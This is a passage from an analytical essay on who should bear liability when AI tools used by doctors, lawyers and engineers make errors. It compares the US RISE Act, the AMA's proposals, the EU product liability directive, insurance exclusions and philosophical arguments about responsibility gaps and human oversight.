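Utah's agreement leaves injured patients free to sue Doctronic. A bill before the US Senate would stop many patients from suing the developer of an AI tool that their doctor used. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, wants to protect doctors and hold developers and hospitals liable. The European Union has passed a directive that makes developers easier to sue and leaves claims against doctors largely unchanged.

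### Immunity for developers who publish

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers errors that an AI product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. A learned professional has specialized training and a licence, owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools". Doctors, lawyers and engineers can qualify.

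The developer would be immune from civil liability for such errors if it met three conditions. Before releasing the product, it must publish a model card, which describes the training data, tests and their results, intended uses and known limitations. It must also publish the model specification, the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the hidden prompt a chatbot receives before the user's question, and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers during training. The developer may black out trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. Finally, it must give professionals clear documentation of how the product can fail and what it is suitable for.

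This goes well beyond the learned intermediary rule, which limits only claims over a failure to warn. The bill's definition of an error includes false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so it would protect careless developers. They would lose the immunity only for recklessness or wilful misconduct. Patients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The immunity also would not cover uses outside professional practice. PYMNTS notes that the bill would not affect self-driving cars, for example.

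A developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product can fail. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its tool misses tumours on images from a new type of scanner. The deadline is 31 March, so a patient whose tumour the tool misses on 20 March could not sue unless the developer's silence was reckless. Thirty days may be reasonable for rewriting a technical document, but a developer could send hospitals a one-line warning the same day.

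The definition of a learned professional could cost developers more than the deadline does. If a doctor approves a recommendation within two seconds, a patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor exercised no independent judgment and that the immunity therefore never applied. Developers would then have a reason to design software that makes doctors stop and think, though they might instead just add a box for the doctor to tick.

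A press release from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), says that professionals would keep a legal duty to "verify the system's outputs". The bill contains no such duty. Its findings mention only an obligation to understand what a tool can and cannot do. Whether a doctor was negligent would still depend on state malpractice law, and a doctor who reasonably relied on a good tool may not be negligent. If the developer is also immune, the patient may be unable to recover damages from either.

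The RISE Act has not become law. It would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, but PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*, still listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in mid-2026. A selective list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026) showed only one enacted by 3 August, a different bill. The RISE Act will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

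### What a model card tells a doctor about one scan

Lummis's office says the published documents would let professionals understand a product before they rely on it. A good model card, for example, could show the doctor with the brain scan whether the developer had tested the tool on children or on images from her hospital's scanner. She could then stop using it for cases where it had not been tested.

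The doctor could not learn from the card whether the tool was right about a particular patient. Suppose that, according to the card, the tool misses 6% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and that 20 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a tumour. For every 1,000 patients, the tool will clear about 931 healthy ones and miss about 1.2 tumours, so roughly one in 780 cleared patients has a tumour. Knowing the size of the risk may help the doctor decide whom to scan again in three months, but she still has no way to tell which cleared patient has the tumour.

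The model specification would help with other mistakes. If a chatbot's hidden prompt included an instruction to recommend cheaper drugs, a doctor who read it would know to ask about alternatives. But many image-reading tools have no prompt, and their behaviour depends on millions of numerical settings that no doctor could interpret.

The RISE Act suits lawyers better than doctors. It gives developers the same immunity when an AI invents a legal case as when it misses a tumour, although only the lawyer can easily catch the mistake.

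### The AMA's plan

In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarizes the brief's argument that doctors should not have to keep AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

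In November, the AMA turned this into a request for legislation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it still injures a patient. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible if they require doctors to use a particular product and its errors cause harm. Under its plan, AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

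The brief also targets indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In such a clause, a buyer promises to cover the seller's losses from lawsuits. If a patient won $1 million from a developer, the developer could make the hospital that bought its software cover the loss. A law making developers liable would therefore change little unless it also restricted these clauses.

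Parts of the plan were already in an earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News. Under that policy, whoever requires the use of AI must bear "all applicable liability", and developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis. The November policy is broader because it would also protect doctors who chose the tool themselves.

The AMA represents the physicians its plan would protect, and its other positions on AI also suit them. In June it adopted policies that it describes as keeping AI under physicians' oversight. In August it published a framework in which, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), it insists that doctors cannot be replaced. Doctors would keep control of the decision but hand over much of the financial risk, so a patient might reasonably ask what their oversight is for if they are not liable when it fails.

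The AMA's best answer is that doctors can oversee only what is visible to them. Bettelheim describes two of the situations behind the plan: a triage system may misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing, or a system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. The doctor has had no chance to prevent the harm in the first situation, but she may have had one in the second, because a missing blood test is often visible in the patient's record.

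"As intended" would also need a careful definition. A developer's instructions could require the doctor to confirm every result. No doctor can confirm that a clean brain scan is truly clean, so none could claim to have followed the instructions, and the protection would be worthless. But a doctor might also follow every instruction and still ignore a symptom that should have made her doubt the result. Company directors lose their protection if they ignore warning signs, and doctors should too.

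Healthcare Brew (2025) reports that the federation of state medical boards, unlike the AMA, suggested holding clinicians rather than AI makers liable for AI's errors. But the boards decide on licences and discipline, not damages, so a state could adopt the AMA's rule on who pays and still let its board discipline a doctor who never looked at the patient's record.

### Replies from developers and hospitals

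In material published with the RISE Act, Lummis's office argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between state laws discourage investment. Those differences are a good reason for a single federal standard, though not necessarily for immunity. The argument about responsible use is weaker for tools that doctors cannot check, because responsible use would not have prevented a patient's injury.

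Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for anyone else to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both groups were addressing the FDA's review of its rules for AI devices, not the AMA's plan. Still, the hospitals' position fits the half of the AMA's plan that concerns developers, though hospitals have less reason to like the half that concerns them.

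A hospital could make a strong case against a rule that held it liable for every error of a tool it required doctors to use, but not for the errors of an optional one. If doctors miss 10% of tumours of a certain type and the tool misses 6%, requiring the tool helps patients. But under that rule the hospital might make the tool optional, and some doctors would then ignore it and miss more tumours. A better rule would make the hospital liable for choosing the tool carelessly, installing it badly or failing to monitor it, whether or not doctors had to use it.

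### Europe's new product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive lists software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes AI systems, whether they run on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product.

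A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour does not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a tool to find every tumour. The patient would have a better case if the tool missed twice as many tumours as its developer had stated, or if it did badly on patients like her and the developer had given no warning. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A developer that controls its software's updates is responsible for defects that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

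The patient rarely has the evidence to prove any of this, so the directive gives her two kinds of help. First, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. For instance, she could ask for the results of the developer's tests on people her age.

Courts must also presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them. They presume a defect if the developer refuses to disclose evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. They presume causation if the product was defective and the injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or causation, she only has to show that it is likely. The recitals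 list machine learning and the need to explain how an AI system works internally as examples of such complexity. These presumptions remove much of the legal advantage that developers of opaque models may have in the United States.

Developers can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence should rarely help a developer that never tested its tool on older patients, because a test would have revealed the problem.

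They may also argue that a wrong answer is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who did so suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The developer of a chatbot that gives general health advice could try to rely on that ruling. The argument looks weak for a tumour detector, because the software's purpose is to produce a correct result from a patient's scan.

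The directive covers death and personal injury, so a pedestrian injured when an AI-designed bridge collapses may have a claim against the software's developer. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a client who loses a lawsuit because her lawyer's AI missed a precedent must rely on other law.

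### What the directive leaves to negligence law

Each country's law still governs claims against doctors, lawyers and engineers for their own mistakes. A patient who sues her doctor will usually still have to prove fault, and the directive's presumptions do not help her.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies that supplied or used high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence about those systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

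Patients lost less from the withdrawal than it might seem. The proposal's recitals excluded harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that people could trace such harm to a human act in the usual way. The proposal would therefore not have helped a patient suing a doctor who read an AI result and signed her own report, even though that claim is difficult because the doctor could not check the result.

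### One missed tumour under the three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to run every brain scan through an AI tool. The tool misses a patient's tumour, the doctor misses it too, and a competent colleague probably would have as well. The delayed diagnosis causes harm that a court values at $1 million. The developer had discovered 20 days earlier that the tool did badly on images from that hospital's scanner, and had told nobody.

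| | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Pays nothing, because she was not negligent | Pays only if it was negligent | Immune, unless its silence was reckless |
| AMA's plan | Protected if she used the tool as intended | Liable because it required the tool | Liable, with compulsory insurance |
| EU directive | Pays only if national law finds her at fault | Pays only if national law finds it at fault | Pays if the tool was defective |

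Under the RISE Act the patient may well receive nothing. If the developer had kept quiet for 40 days instead of 20, it would lose its immunity for harm that the delay caused, but the patient would still have to win an ordinary claim under state law. Under the AMA's plan the hospital and the developer would pay, and a legislature would have to decide how to divide the $1 million between them. In Europe, the developer's internal reports about the scanner would be strong evidence of a defect, and the developer would probably pay the whole sum.

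Now suppose the doctor had also overlooked a letter in the file reporting a suspicious mass on an earlier scan. Under the RISE Act, she or her employer would pay, and the developer would still be immune. Under the AMA's plan, she might escape liability, unless the law made an exception for warning signs. In the EU, the patient could sue both the doctor and the developer. The doctor's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the patient, though national law might let the developer recover part of the money from the doctor afterwards.

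The European result is the best of the three for this patient. It is also the most sensible, because the developer was the only party that knew about the fault, and it could have prevented the harm by messaging its customers. But the directive does less for a patient whose tumour is among the 6% that the tool normally misses. If the tool is as safe as anyone could expect and the doctor was careful, none of these rules, except perhaps the AMA's, requires anyone to compensate her.

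### Treating the doctor, hospital and developer as one enterprise

Some legal scholars would not require patients to find out who was at fault. David Vladeck, a law professor who had run consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed this approach in 2014 for driverless car accidents. He borrowed the idea of a common enterprise, which American courts use to hold closely connected companies responsible for one another's conduct. Other writers have since applied the idea to medicine.

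Under such a rule, the patient could collect the full $1 million from the doctor, the hospital or the developer, and they would divide the cost among themselves. She would not have to prove whether the training data, the scanner's settings or the doctor's reading was at fault. The doctor, hospital and developer also know far more than she does about what happened, and can agree in advance who will pay for what.

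That freedom to agree could also let a large developer insist on an indemnification clause and pass the whole cost to a small clinic, which is the AMA's complaint. A doctor could end up paying for a fault in software she did not choose. A legislature could avoid this by limiting her share to harm her own negligence caused.

Fixed shares would create another problem. A proposed resolution from the Kentucky Medical Association (2026) would make health insurers and their software vendors "share equal" liability when insurers use AI to dictate what care is medically necessary. Equal shares are simple, but they weaken each party's reason to be careful. Suppose a hospital could prevent $240,000 of injuries a year by spending $100,000 on monitoring its AI tool. If it pays a third of all damages, the monitoring saves it only $80,000, so it loses $20,000 a year. Shares based on fault would restore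 the incentive. The parties would again argue about who was to blame, but only after the patient had been paid.

### What insurers are excluding

All of these schemes work only if the liable party can pay, and most professionals rely on insurance for that. Many professional policies were written before AI was widely used and do not mention it. A doctor with such a policy is probably covered for a mistake she made with an AI tool, because the claim against her is still for malpractice.

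Some insurers have started to exclude AI explicitly. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy, including the errors-and-omissions cover that protects many professionals when clients sue them. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those exclusions apply to general business liability cover, so they matter less to a doctor or lawyer sued over her advice.

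An absolute exclusion could leave a professional uninsured for mistakes that AI barely affected. If an engineer used a chatbot to tidy the wording of a report and then made her own arithmetic error, her insurer might argue that the claim arose from the use of AI. She would also have a reason to hide how she used the chatbot, which would make it harder for a client or a licensing board to find out what went wrong. An exclusion that applied only to output nobody had reviewed would be fairer and would encourage her to review what the chatbot wrote.

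Doctors mostly make mistakes independently, so an insurer that covers thousands of them can predict its annual losses fairly well. But a fault in one AI tool can injure patients in hundreds of hospitals at once, which gives insurers a better reason for caution than unfamiliarity with the technology. If a tool reads two million scans a year and a bad update causes one more harmful miss in every 10,000 scans, it will injure 200 patients in a year. At $500,000 each, their claims would come to $100 million, and a developer's $5 million insurance policy would cover only ten of them. The AMA wants developers to carry "adequate" insurance, and the amount would have to reflect how widely their tools are used.

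Other insurers are willing to cover these risks. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies in 2025 through underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. They cover losses when an AI system performs worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it. To price such a policy, the insurer has to test the system, and it loses money if it overestimates how good the system is. A hospital could therefore learn something about the system from the premium that it would not learn from the developer's brochure. But such a policy does not cover losses from the 6% of tumours that the tool was already missing when the insurer tested it.

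## Whether accountability without checking is coherent

An insurer can pay for a missed tumour without deciding whether the doctor deserved blame. A licensing board has to decide that, and so does a patient who wants to know whether to trust the doctor again. Both should consider who could have found the mistake, which differs from case to case.

| Advice | What someone can check | Cost of checking | Who can check | Who answers |
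|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in a prospectus | The contracts and books behind the figures | From a few hours' reading to a full audit | The auditor, and partly the directors | The auditor for certified figures, directors and underwriters for the rest |
| Court citations | Whether each case exists and supports the point | A minute to look up a case, perhaps 20 to read it | The lawyer, her opponent and the judge | The lawyer who signs |
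| Document searches | The share of relevant documents missed | Reading a few thousand documents | The lawyer, and partly her opponent | The lawyer, for a reasonable search |
| Engineering designs | Whether the chosen design is strong enough | From one hand calculation to a second full analysis | The engineer or a second firm | The engineer who seals it |
| Written medical advice | The patient's details and the sources, but often not the diagnosis | Minutes for the details, longer for the sources | The doctor | The doctor |
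| AI readings of scans | The tool's error rate, but rarely a single clean result | Following up many patients for months or years | The hospital, developer or regulator | The doctor, or her employer |
| Heart screening in Alabama | The ultrasound film | One doctor's reading | The clinic's doctors | Undecided for the clinic; the developer escaped the negligence claim |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | Each renewal, or a sample | A doctor's time for each one | The company's doctors and the state | The company; the state will not discipline a doctor who only lends her name |

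In most of these cases, the person held accountable could have made the check or paid someone else to make it. Nobody looked at Joshua Sampson's ultrasound film, but a doctor at the clinic could have, so it makes sense to ask the clinic why none did. In the scan case, however, the doctor is accountable for a missed tumour, but only an institution can collect enough results to learn how often the tool misses one.

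### The argument that blame makes no sense

It seems fair to blame someone for a mistake only if she could have known about it and prevented it. The doctor whose tool missed a tumour on a brain scan did not know about the error and had no way to find out. Anyone who blames her is therefore either treating her unfairly or pretending that she had control.

The best-known version of this argument is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Normally the manufacturer is responsible if a machine does not work as the manual describes, and the operator is responsible for what she does with one that works. She has control because she knows from the manual what to expect. Matthias argued that this arrangement fails when a machine learns from examples, because nobody can read its rules or predict what it will do in a particular case. In his view, nobody can justly be blamed for an error that nobody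 had enough control to prevent.

One of Matthias's examples, similar to the brain scan, is a program that checks lung biopsies for cancer cells in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its designers have set it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it wrongly diagnoses some healthy people with cancer. Matthias thought the programmer had made the right choice and could not justly be blamed for those errors. He also rejected having an expert confirm each result, because anyone who had an expert for every machine would not need the machines.

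Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that go on learning while people use them. If a tumour detector stays the same between updates, a hospital can measure its error rate. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they do not guarantee that the machine will be right, but doctors don't guarantee that they will be right either, and negligence law does not require them to. He was also too quick to rule out experts, since the system in the Swedish mammography trial saved radiologists' time without replacing them. Even if his gap leaves no one responsible for an individual error, people can still answer for what they sell and what they tell buyers about it. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers.

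Some lawmakers have closed the gap through legislation. Yao describes a California law, AB 316, that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability simply because the system acted autonomously. Blycha and colleagues report that in England, an expert group called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in July 2026 that existing private law can generally deal with accidental harm from AI. The group did not settle how to treat agents that carry out many steps on their own, or harm to which several AI systems contributed. Rules like these determine whom a court can hold liable, but they do not give that person any more control over the error, and this lack of control was Matthias's concern.

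*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses more on who escapes blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's designers and its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American journalists wrote mostly about the pilots' confusion and less about the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their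 flying hours monitoring automated systems, so they had little practice flying by hand.

The pilots did make fatal mistakes, so operators are sometimes to blame, but the example shows how easily others escape blame when an explanation stops at the operator. Elish was writing about public opinion rather than legal liability, but the two can influence each other, especially where juries decide malpractice claims.

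Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The technician had no way of knowing, and investigators traced the error to the software. The doctor with the clean brain scan is in much the same position, except that the tool may not have malfunctioned. If it misses 6% of tumours, as its developer said it would, missing one is not a malfunction, so people may blame only the doctor.

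Green (2021) aims the argument at lawmakers. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. The policies then make faulty tools look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises a similar concern about "scapegoating". It argues that human oversight often fails for reasons outside the overseer's control, and that UK and EU law should account for this when assigning responsibility.

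Green's criticism applies fairly well to the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, because doctors in the experiments often accepted bad advice. But flawed review can still help. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a Michigan system that accused people of benefit fraud. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. If the two groups of cases were similar, the reviewers prevented a great deal of harm. Even so, no agency should accept a 44% error rate, and the reviewers' presence could have made the system look safer than it was.

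### Disagreeing with a better system

The doctor's position gets worse if the law also requires her to use the tool. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) calls this "dual liability exposure" because she may be liable both for relying on a wrong recommendation and for failing to use an accurate tool. Liability for failing to use a tool is still mostly a prediction. But as Blycha and colleagues say of company directors, the standard of care rises as effective and affordable tools become available.

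A doctor's duty to follow a tool and her duty to answer for its mistakes are compatible as long as each requires only reasonable care. They become incoherent if she must follow the tool and also answer for every mistake it makes. It would be hard for her to avoid this problem by overruling the tool when it is wrong, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer. The AI is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

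AI right, doctor wrong: 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425

Doctor right, AI wrong: 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425

The doctor and the AI disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the AI is right in about 77% of those (0.1425 / 0.185). Over 10,000 cases, a doctor who always follows the AI will make 500 mistakes, while one who overrules it whenever they disagree will make 1,500.

Overruling the AI helps only if she has information that distinguishes the 23% of disagreements in which she is right. Suppose a letter in the patient's file, or some other fact the AI did not have, supports her answer in 60% of the disagreements where she is right and 10% of those where she is wrong. If she overrules the AI only when she has such a fact, she will correct 255 of its mistakes and add about 143, raising accuracy from 95% to 96.1%. If such facts instead support her in 20% of the disagreements where she is wrong, she will correct 255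 mistakes and add 285. Acting on a fact that supports her answer improves accuracy only if such facts turn up more than 3.3 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. Her confidence alone is unlikely to meet that test.

Their errors are probably not independent, since a faint tumour is hard for both to see. In the next table, their accuracy stays the same, but there are differences in how often both are wrong about the same case.

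| Both wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | AI mistakes she disagrees with, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 75% | 500 |
| 0.75% of cases (independent errors) | 18.5% | 77% | 425 |
| 3% of cases | 14% | 86% | 200 |
| 5% of cases | 10% | 100% | 0 |

The more the professional's errors overlap with the AI's, the less often she is right when they disagree, and the fewer of its mistakes she can catch. Even if they never made the same mistake, the AI would be right in three disagreements out of four.

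However, when she and the AI disagree, she can order another test or ask a colleague instead of choosing between the two answers. If that always settled the disagreement correctly, the final answer would be wrong only when she and the AI had both been wrong. With independent errors, that is 0.75% of cases, though she would have to form her own opinion about every patient and order further checks for 18.5% of them. A licensing board can fairly ask why she ignored a disagreement when a safe and quick test was available, but it can't fairly expect her to have caught a shared mistake that a competent colleague would also have made.

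*Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* recommends that hospitals formally protect doctors who override a flawed AI recommendation. But nobody knows for certain that a recommendation is flawed when the doctor has to decide, so the protection would need to cover a doctor who had a good reason to overrule the AI and turned out to be wrong. A doctor who overrules it correctly rarely needs protection, because her patient has come to no harm.

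### What the person is there to do

The argument so far has assumed that the doctor is there to correct the AI. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a person in the loop, and several have nothing to do with accuracy. She may correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, or show respect for the people it affects. She may also be there to take responsibility, to show that someone has addressed the risks, to slow the system down, to keep her job, or to help people use the system.

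The nurse practitioner who went through HeartWise's report with Sampson was helping him use a system. A doctor who only lends her name to prescription renewals in Utah comes closer to serving as evidence that somebody has done something. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which job the person is meant to do, because each job requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, someone who explains a decision only needs to understand it, and someone whose only job is to absorb liability needs no powers.

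Crootof and colleagues think a person might legitimately be held responsible if she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A lawyer checking citations has all four, and so did the doctors at the clinic in Alabama. The doctor with the brain scan can order another test, has the training to decide when one is needed, and may have the time, but she lacks the information to know which clean result to doubt.

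Some clinical software, for example, comes with a disclaimer that it only presents information for the doctor to consider. On paper, she keeps the authority to decide and therefore the responsibility. That is reasonable when the software shows her a drug interaction that she can look up. It is much less reasonable when the software presents a conclusion she cannot assess, and the disclaimer does not change that.

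### Responsibility and payment without fault

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that people can be responsible without being at fault. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), he compared acting to placing a bet. People take credit when their actions turn out well, even if luck helped, so he reasoned that it is fair to hold them responsible when things turn out badly, provided they are generally capable of succeeding.

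Patients thank the doctor for the tumours she finds with the tool's help, so she can hardly say that the ones it misses have nothing to do with her. She owes those patients an explanation and prompt treatment even if she was careful. But taking away her licence on the same ground would be wrong, because discipline is a judgment about how she practises, and one unlucky result is almost no evidence of that.

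The developer and the hospital are placing bets too. The developer earns money from every scan, and the hospital may save its radiologists' time, so by Honoré's reasoning both should share the losses. The RISE Act would do nearly the opposite by letting developers keep their earnings while protecting them from most claims.

Liability can also be defended by its effects, whether or not anyone deserves blame. If lawyers had to pay for every invented case, they would have a reason to look up their citations, though fines do not seem to have stopped the problem so far. The doctor with the clean scan can do much less to avoid paying. In the earlier example of a tool that misses 6% of tumours, she would have to rescan about 780 cleared patients to reach one with a tumour, and might still miss it.

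An incentive works better on someone who can improve or monitor the tool. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes moving liability from the people in the loop to the organizations outside it that make the AI product. It argues that current law, including the limits on liability that companies write into contracts, distances these organizations from the harm they cause. This shift makes sense for missed tumours but little sense for invented citations, which the lawyer can catch more easily than anyone else.

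Insurance is a more natural way to handle errors that nobody could have prevented. Matthias noted that society uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. But a doctor's malpractice insurance does not do this reliably, because a patient generally has to prove negligence before the insurer must pay. A scheme that paid every patient harmed by a missed tumour would have to drop that requirement, and then there would be little reason to base it on the doctor's insurance. The hospital or developer knows more about the tool's error rate and could arrange the cover itself.

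### Responsibility for choosing to rely

A driver who falls asleep at the wheel cannot control her car, but people blame her for driving when she knew she was tired. They could similarly blame a professional for her earlier decision to rely on a system she could not check.

The foreseeability of AI errors is a good answer to part of Matthias's argument. Restrepo and colleagues argue that invented citations are a foreseeable risk of using language models, so a lawyer cannot claim they were unimaginable. Blycha and colleagues add that the legal test is whether a person could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. If everyone knows that an AI agent may behave unpredictably, that unpredictability is part of the risk its user takes on.

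The argument is strongest in a case like one decided by the Supreme Court of New South Wales in 2026. Two directors of a company called Lanmar asked ChatGPT how to deal with a fellow director who was also a minority shareholder. They followed a strategy based on employment law when they should have applied company law, and the court found they had acted oppressively. The judge said ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of advisor" on Australian corporate law. The directors might not have been able to spot the error themselves, but they could have asked a lawyer.

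It also suits the clinic in Alabama if, as one expert testified, the HeartWise program was not meant for people as young as Sampson.

The argument fails for the doctor with the brain scan if the tool is suitable for her patient and more accurate than she is. In the calculation above, she would make 500 mistakes by always relying on the AI and 1,500 by always trusting herself. Relying on the AI was the right decision, so nobody can trace the blame for one of the 500 mistakes to it. She is more like a driver who was awake and had a stroke without warning. And if her hospital requires doctors to use the tool, the decision was not hers.

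### Answering for the process instead of each result

People choose the tool, though, and can test and monitor it. The most promising reply to Matthias is to hold them accountable for those tasks instead of for each result. Control over the process is then enough for accountability, even if nobody can predict an individual answer.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A hospital that can't decide what result its AI tool will give for the next scan still has control at a higher level, because it can require the tool to miss no more than 6% of tumours, follow up patients to measure the miss rate, and stop using the tool if the rate rises. These steps cover the three tasks that Chin and colleagues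 think any system of control must perform: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening.

American courts already hold a lawyer accountable for how she searched for documents, rather than for every document she missed. But an engineer can analyse the chosen design, so it is reasonable to hold her accountable for it as well as for her methods.

An individual doctor usually lacks the data to monitor an AI tool. Suppose she reads scans from 1,000 patients a year, 20 of whom have a tumour. A tool with a 6% miss rate would miss about one of these tumours, and a tool with a 12% miss rate about two. If she learned of exactly two misses, she could not tell which tool she had, because the chance of that result is 22% with the better tool and 27% with the worse one. She might also have to wait years to learn of them. Fifty doctors who pooled their results would have 1,000 tumours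 to study, and could easily tell the better tool's 60 or so misses from the worse one's 120.

She may also lack the power to act on the data. She probably didn't select the tool, can't change its settings, and may not be allowed to stop using it. If a licensing board made her accountable for selecting and monitoring it, she would be in a new moral crumple zone, this time taking the blame for decisions made by the hospital's purchasing department.

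A fairer approach divides responsibility according to what each party can find out. The hospital should answer for its choice of tool, testing before the tool is introduced, patient follow-up, and what it tells its doctors. The doctor should answer for using the tool on the right patients, responding to facts the tool did not have, and reporting the mistakes she discovers. In March 2026, the Federal Court of Australia drew a similar line within a company. It found that two senior executives of the casino group Star Entertainment had breached their duty of care, partly by failing to tell the board about risks, but dismissed the claims against the non-executive directors.

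Green would also move the main responsibility from the individual to the institution. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that any human oversight works, before using it. The public would then have to review and approve the justification. Hospitals could adopt the requirement for justification and evidence with little change. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch an AI tool's mistakes could add scans with known tumours that the tool had missed, and measure how many the radiologists found. Public approval of every tool would be slow, and few members of the public could judge the evidence, so review by a body such as NICE seems a better fit for medicine.

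One danger is that a hospital committee can approve tools and file monthly reports without ever withdrawing one, while patients fare no better. The hospital should therefore set in advance the miss rate at which it will stop using a tool, and name the person with the authority to stop it. A regulator could then discipline or fine somebody for ignoring that limit, without having to decide who was to blame for any particular missed tumour.

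Small practices are harder to fit into this arrangement. The two family doctors in Alabama owned their clinic and could choose its screening program, but they had far too few patients to test one. They could have asked the developer for test results, looked for an independent evaluation, or decided not to offer the program if neither existed. A small practice could also send its results to a shared register that monitors the program for all its users. It would then be fair to ask its doctors why they bought an untested program or ignored a warning from the register, but not why they failed to detect a change in the error rate from a handful of patients.
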